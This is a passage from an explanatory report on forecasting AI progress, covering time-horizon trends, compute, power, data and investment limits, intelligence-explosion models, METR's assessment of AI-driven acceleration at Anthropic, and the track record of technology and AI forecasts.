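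An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the date. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the date would be about four months later at the faster rate and eight months later at the slower one. Even Naam's 33-fold gap amounts to only five doublings. An error in the doubling time matters more because it accumulates with every doubling. If OpenAI's 80% horizon kept doubling only every 19 months, as it did between March and October, it would not reach a work-year until about 2047.

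One comparison suggests that time horizons may already be growing more slowly than the faster rate, a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown from 16 hours in April to about 60 in November. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's capability index into time horizons and got 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. But Todd's estimate is indirect, and the 16-hour figure was at the limit of what METR could measure, so an error in either could explain the difference.

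A 2,000-hour horizon would also be far from superintelligence by DeepMind's definition, which uses a comparison group of 20,000 experts doing 200,000 person-years of work. We can't just extend METR's trend line to that figure, because the experts divide their work and METR counts only tasks that don't easily split into independent parts. METR would treat a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

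Checking the trend will get harder as time horizons grow. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so timing a single 2,000-hour task the same way would take four professionals a year of full-time work each.

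## What drives the growth in AI ability, and what could speed it up or stop it?

AI has improved because companies have bought better chips, spent more money on them and found more efficient algorithms. Each of these trends could slow down for its own reasons. AI is also starting to help with AI research, which could make the algorithms improve much faster. The date when AI can complete a task that would take a person a year, whether 2028, 2034 or never, depends on how these trends continue.

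### Three factors that multiply

Genewein and colleagues put a number on each factor. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the amount of calculation needed to reach a fixed level of performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The product is

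1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

and they round it down to ten. They call the result growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If it continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten billion times.

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, algorithms account for 45 per cent of this growth, investment for 38 per cent and better hardware for 17 per cent. So more than a third of the growth depends on companies being willing and able to spend two and a half times as much each year as the year before.

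Some recent estimates put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold. This gain is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers must estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one, and nobody trains old methods at today's scale.

### Scaling laws

More effective compute makes models better in a surprisingly regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

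L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of new text, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Formulas like this are called scaling laws.

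Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable error by about 30 per cent, and halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much. In a later reanalysis of the same data, the tenfold increase cuts the error by about a third.

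Increasing inputs tenfold therefore reduces error by a fairly small amount, but this can greatly increase a model's ability. For example, if a model fails at 2 per cent of the steps in a task, and one failure ruins the whole task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. Halving the failure rate to 1 per cent roughly doubles that length, to 69 steps.

Whether ability grows slowly or explosively thus depends partly on the unit used to measure it. When effective compute grows roughly tenfold in a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points, which looks linear. By the conversion in the last section, those 14 points correspond to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, or tasks about seven times as long. Genewein and colleagues say that continued exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything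 in between. They also note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

### Power and chips to 2030

Developers do not publish how much compute they use to train their largest models. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about 10^27 operations, which would be close to the long-run trend that Epoch AI has measured. Genewein and colleagues say that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Growth at that rate from 10^27 operations in 2026 would bring the largest run to about 2.6 × 10^29 operations in 2030.

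In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether scaling could continue to 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by then, which is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. It found that electric power was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips.

A rough calculation shows why. A 100-day run of 2.6 × 10^29 operations would need about 74 million H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is about five times the world's present stock of AI chips, which already draws more than 10 gigawatts. At today's efficiency, the run would draw about 50 gigawatts. If chips keep becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, it would draw about 13 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

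Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a network of sites across the United States 2 to 45 gigawatts. A run of this size would probably need several sites. Thirteen gigawatts is less than 3 per cent of US electricity use, so the country could generate it. But generating it in time would be difficult, because American power projects have often waited years for permission to connect to the grid. A company can avoid some of this wait by building its own gas plant, if it can get turbines.

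The chips come from a very narrow supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Epoch AI expected enough production by 2030 for a single training run to use between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents, a range that includes the 74 million in the example. If growth in the world's stock of chips slowed from tripling in 2025 to doubling in each of the next four years, the example run would use just under a third of the stock. Developers would also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. A blockade of Taiwan, which trend lines don't account for, would upset any such projection.

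### Money and data

At about $30,000 each, 74 million H100s would cost $2.2 trillion. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the same capacity would cost about $440 billion in 2030, not counting the buildings and power plants. The developer doesn't have to earn all of that back from a single training run, because it can use the same chips for other work afterwards.

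The growth rate of investment is harder to sustain than the cost of one run. Suppose the industry invests $500 billion in 2026, which is roughly the right order of magnitude. If investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Investors would spend that much only if AI had already raised the world's output enormously, or if they firmly expected it to. Investment growth is therefore the most likely of the three factors to slow down before 2030, even if AI continues to sell well.

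Text may run short even sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute yields the lowest error when a model trains on about 20 tokens of text per adjustable number. By that rule, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one of 2.6 × 10^29 needs more than 900 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations. If training runs grow fourfold a year from 10^27 operations, they would reach that size in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to match the stock of text between 2026 and 2032.

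Developers can respond to a shortage of text by training on images and video, generating artificial text, or having models practise on tasks whose answers can be checked, a form of reinforcement learning. This practice produces new data, but mainly for checkable tasks, so a shortage would probably make AI's abilities more uneven.

Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the recent speed to it and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold in a few months by taking compute from other work. Once the share reaches half, the amount can grow hardly any faster than the developer's total compute. The prediction is reasonable, but public measurements show no slowdown so far, and METR's study of Anthropic, described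 below, found faster progress in 2026.

### If spending stops growing

If investment levelled off while chips and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of just under a year. Growth would be a little faster than this for the first few years, because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to the ones it has.

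The same two factors make existing abilities cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the compute for a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but some of that fall comes from competition between sellers. If the estimate is right, a small business could afford the most expensive AI results of 2026 ten years later, even if the most capable systems gained no new abilities in that time.

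The estimate assumes that algorithms will keep improving even if spending stops growing, which is doubtful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the measured gain from algorithms comes from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If the largest models stopped growing, those methods would yield less. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

### The distance to physical limits

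Today's chips are still so far from Landauer's limit that physics will not stop hardware from improving within the next few years. No comparable theorem shows how far software is from its limit. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, assumed in 2025 that software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. They based this partly on how little computation a human brain seems to need for what it learns. If efficiency tripled every year, 6 orders of magnitude would take about 13 years and 16 would take about 34. The width of the range suggests that the limit is close to unknown, but even the lower end would allow a millionfold improvement.

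### When AI does the research

In Good's intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The explosion would happen only if better AI sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

A simple model puts both effects into one number. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

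S = R^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, this is about 0.89, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, it is about 1.35, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that the number of chips does not change.

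| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings multiply the level of software about a thousandfold. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years and seven months. Nobody expects that, and r would have to fall as software neared its limits. But the model shows that feedback alone is not enough for an explosion.

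Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the researchers are no cleverer than before. He treats this as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The models do not specify how fast intelligence itself would then grow.

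### What r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year while effort grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. If effort grows fourfold, r is only 0.8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as effort. The number of researchers has grown more slowly than the compute they use for experiments, so counting only people gives a higher r than counting compute as well.

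Published estimates of r are uncertain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values in some other fields, such as image recognition. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take 0.6 times as long. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. These percentages mostly follow from the ranges they chose as inputs.

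In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as sustained, accelerating growth needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping computer chip density growing at its historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

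That example is weaker than it looks. In the same data, chip density grew about 35 per cent a year and research effort only about 7 per cent. The corresponding r is about 5, far above the level needed for an explosion, but none occurred because chips did not do the research. Ideas can get much harder to find and a doubling of research effort can still more than double performance, because r already includes the growing difficulty.

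Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns is better. In chess, weather forecasting and some other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like a chess rating, even very rapid growth in the number of AI researchers might make the best system only moderately cleverer each year. But as the 34-step task showed, a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another, and it isn't obvious which scale matches what people care about.

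### Too few chips for the experiments

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, because testing a new training method requires training a model with it. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips does not, most of the researchers may have to wait for chips.

Economists describe this with a formula for how two inputs combine. If labour L and computing power C matter equally and both start at 1, the speed of research is

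(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. With ρ at −1, an unlimited number of researchers can make research only twice as fast as long as C stays at 1. With ρ at −0.4, a typical value in studies of labour and machinery in ordinary industries, the limit is about 5.7 times. With ρ at −0.2, it is 32 times, and when ρ is zero or higher there is no limit.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute in AI research, using data from four companies between 2014 and 2024. In their main analysis, researchers could replace it easily. In a second analysis of the same data, which took into account that useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do, researchers could hardly replace it at all. The second analysis seems more realistic for ideas that researchers can only test at full size, and the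 first for ideas they can test on a small model.

AIs doing research could also use their chips better than people do, by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping the hopeless ones early. But the argument that compute limits progress is more convincing than the general claim that ideas run out, because compute is a specific thing that more thinking does not produce. Limited compute can hold back AI research in much the same way that slow experiments hold back laboratory science.

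### The time one generation takes

Ord adds a limit that the usual equations leave out. He uses "generation time" to mean the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If this time never falls below some fixed minimum, the growth curve never becomes vertical, however large the improvements are.

Growth can still become very steep when every generation takes the same time. Suppose that each generation takes four months, and that the first doubles some measure of ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After ten generations, or 40 months, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^55, which is about 36 million billion. A fixed generation time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out the rapid growth that people worry about.

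Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a date on which it becomes infinite. If a quantity A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.2 but infinite for f(A) = A log A. In the second case, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it remains finite at every date. Economists usually model growth as proportional to a power of A, which leaves out this case. Ord therefore thinks a true singularity is somewhat less likely than those models imply.

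He thinks faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time. Training a large model from scratch now takes months, but developers can improve an existing one in weeks with further training, or in days by giving it better tools, though the improvements that take days are smaller. If AI research sped up greatly, long training runs would take up a larger share of the total time. S-curves in other technologies often begin to flatten when one such step stops improving.

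### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The feedback has begun, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much faster the company's models are improving and how far AI is responsible. Infobae reports that METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, the material Anthropic shared included benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

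METR's main result is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 mentioned earlier (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which it measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the company makes about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

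The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for possible errors in the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Part of the increase may therefore come from Anthropic overtaking its rivals rather than from the whole field moving faster. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. *Over eight months of progress in two*, the forum post about Mythos, had already suggested that Anthropic may optimize its models more for its internal benchmarks than for others. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

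**How much of the acceleration is due to AI.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. By this estimate, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

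Anthropic's staff report much larger individual gains. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speedup for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Amdahl's law explains some of the difference. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

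The public cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The factor of 1.9 has a published method, but the 80 per cent rests almost entirely on METR's judgment.

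There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, whose public risk report said in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and found it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

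The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there, and the company has said it will have stronger security in place by the time it reaches that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

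### From twice as fast to an explosion

Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year. In a simple version of the arithmetic, the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth then takes half a year, the two after that take a quarter of a year, and so on, so all the further progress takes no more than one year in total.

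The supposition is the weak point, because METR's data contain only one increase in pace. The simplest description of them is a line that becomes steeper around October 2025 and then stays straight. The same line would appear if r were below 1 and AI had sped up research only once. Showing that the acceleration feeds on itself would require the pace to rise again in 2027 because the better models of 2026 had sped up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas had slowed it. Today's figure could be 1.3 or 3, which is too imprecise to detect such a change quickly.

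METR's interviews suggest that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with people in charge of the research, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The formula for r, however, assumes that AI supplies all the effort. While people still do an essential part of the work, their time limits the gain, just as a shortage of chips would. That limit disappears when AI takes over their part, so automating the last tenth of the work could have a larger effect than automating the first nine tenths.

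METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute for training, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The finding on compute is notable because sceptics often argue that compute will limit progress. But METR said its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Some bottlenecks may also stay hidden until the research steps before them get faster.

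### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also deliberately lengthen the generation time. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next base model in January, at least six weeks later than planned, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes both measures and adds that Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

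Tech Trenches is sceptical, partly for good reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay to investors in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

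A fixed wait slows AI development more when the other steps are faster. A 14-day wait would lengthen a four-month generation by about 12 per cent, but if AI shortened a generation to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. A 90-day wait would lengthen a four-month generation by three quarters and make a two-week one more than seven times as long. Such rules would therefore slow development relatively little now and limit an intelligence explosion most when it was fastest, provided that every leading developer obeyed them.

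## How well have trend extrapolation and expert forecasts worked?

Predictions that by 2028, or by 2034, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a year depend on a measured trend continuing. Nobody can check yet whether it will, but researchers have checked how well such extrapolations would have worked for older technologies.

### Tests on older technologies

To hindcast a technology's prices, a researcher hides all the prices after a chosen year, forecasts them from the earlier ones, and measures the error. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

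Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because production usually grew exponentially, in which case they predict almost the same costs. Such tests can also help Wright's law by using production figures that a real forecaster would not have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used the true figures for future years and still found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. A third formula, which combined the two laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast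 well.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock of typical size K. If a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is about

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that add up over the years. The τ²/m term comes from the error in estimating μ, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, and the errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts. But the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

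They applied this to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. With μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33, the central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.03, so the 95 per cent range extends from 2 cents to $1.18, and panels have about a 5 per cent chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, which was below the central forecast of 27 cents for that year but still within the range.

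These tests make extrapolation look a little better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over their whole history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. AI is improving faster than most of them, so forecast errors for AI could well be larger.

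Expert forecasts have not worked better than trend extrapolation. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches on energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites their finding that the models were more accurate than the experts, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) adds that all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Experts have also underestimated costs. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

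### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years. The revised rate has held for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M2 Ultra, which joins two chips together, had 134 billion in 2023. That is almost 26 doublings in 52 years.

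The clock speed of processors, or the number of steps they take each second, followed a similar curve and then levelled off. Intel's desktop chips went from 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Another 20 years at that rate would have brought them to more than 3 trillion, but the fastest chip of 2024 reached about 6 billion. Heat was the obstacle, because engineers had kept the heat per square millimetre about constant by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By around 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Chip designers then used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, so computing power kept growing for work that can be divided among them.

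Airliners sped up from about 300 kilometres an hour in the mid-1930s to about 900 in 1958, and they still fly at about that speed. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns much more fuel. Engineers did build a faster airliner, Concorde, but few passengers would pay for the fuel, and many governments banned sonic booms over land. Airlines wanted cheaper seats more than faster flights, and the fuel used per passenger kept falling.

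Nothing in the clock speeds up to 2003 showed that the trend was about to end, though an engineer who understood leakage currents might have predicted it. Both examples also show that one measure can stop improving while engineers make progress in another way.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Most growth eventually follows an S-curve. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and has a ceiling L. After t years an S-curve of the standard (logistic) type has reached

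y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

No realistic measurement could distinguish the three in the first five years. The S-curve falls below the exponential by about the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached, so it is about 3 per cent lower at 3 per cent of the ceiling and 50 per cent lower at half the ceiling. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's time horizons can, a slowdown cannot be clearly detected until the curve is about halfway to its ceiling, when only one doubling is left.

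The same difficulty appears in practice. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fitted S-curves to the number of publications about various medical technologies. It could not fit curves for three of the technologies, which still seemed to be in their exponential phase. A sceptic who says that AI's growth must level off is probably right, but needs separate evidence, such as a limit on electric power, to say where.

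### AI forecasts that were too early or too late

AI has a long record of forecasts that were too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, American hospitals still didn't have enough radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but there were none that year.

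Simon and Hinton both based their forecasts on real successes. Simon's programs proved theorems in logic, and neural networks were getting good at spotting disease in scans. But they were wrong to extrapolate from some tasks to a whole job, in Hinton's case, or to all jobs, in Simon's.

More recently, many forecasts have predicted AI progress later than it happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that AI reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about one time in 43. But AI experts in the same tournament gave only 8.6 per cent, and both groups also underestimated progress on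 other AI benchmarks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, so she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

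It isn't clear that the new guess was better. Benjamin Todd's indirect estimate put the strongest models available in November at 30 to 40 hours, within the range she gave in January. METR's tasks can no longer show which guess was better.

Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 overestimated some results and underestimated others. In the survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned effects in the world, such as revenue and cyberattacks. Respondents expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but the actual score was 81. Their forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure.

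### How "AI 2027" and its predecessor did

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. This was not the group's central forecast. A co-author compared it to an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his own median for the intelligence explosion to 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects to newspapers that presented 2027 as a confident prediction.

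In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the group, compared the scenario with what happened. In February they estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. The predicted SWE-bench score for mid-2025 was 85 per cent, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including one that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

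These grades depend on the graders' choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure from roughly 65 per cent to 75. METR's time horizons were either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, depending on whether they were compared with the scenario's graph or the group's own model, which did not match because the graph contained an error. In another review, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and recorded a clear miss. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which has apparently not happened.

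In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario about the years up to 2026. The AI Futures Project says on its website that the scenario "held up well". Williams agrees, and his view is stronger evidence because he is sceptical of the group's larger claims. However, Kokotajlo expected an AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Meta's program Cicero came close to that in 2022. AI propaganda also seems to have been less effective than he feared.

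If 50 people write scenarios and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking prescient by luck, at least one almost certainly will, and people will remember that one. Kokotajlo's second scenario is better evidence of skill than his first, because readers already knew his name when he published it. But so far it has passed only the easier part of the test, because the events that would distinguish it from an ordinary forecast of rapid progress are set in 2027.

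### Current forecasts

In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts abruptly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without its AI ones. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

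The forecasters extended recent trends in straight or exponential lines, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Their methods are less independent than they look, because most rely on the METR report, whose estimate is imprecise, or on what Anthropic says about itself.

The group's forecasts have also been unstable. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods of forecasting that milestone agreed. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied a speedup that had less than a 4 per cent chance even in the group's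 most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the latest change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

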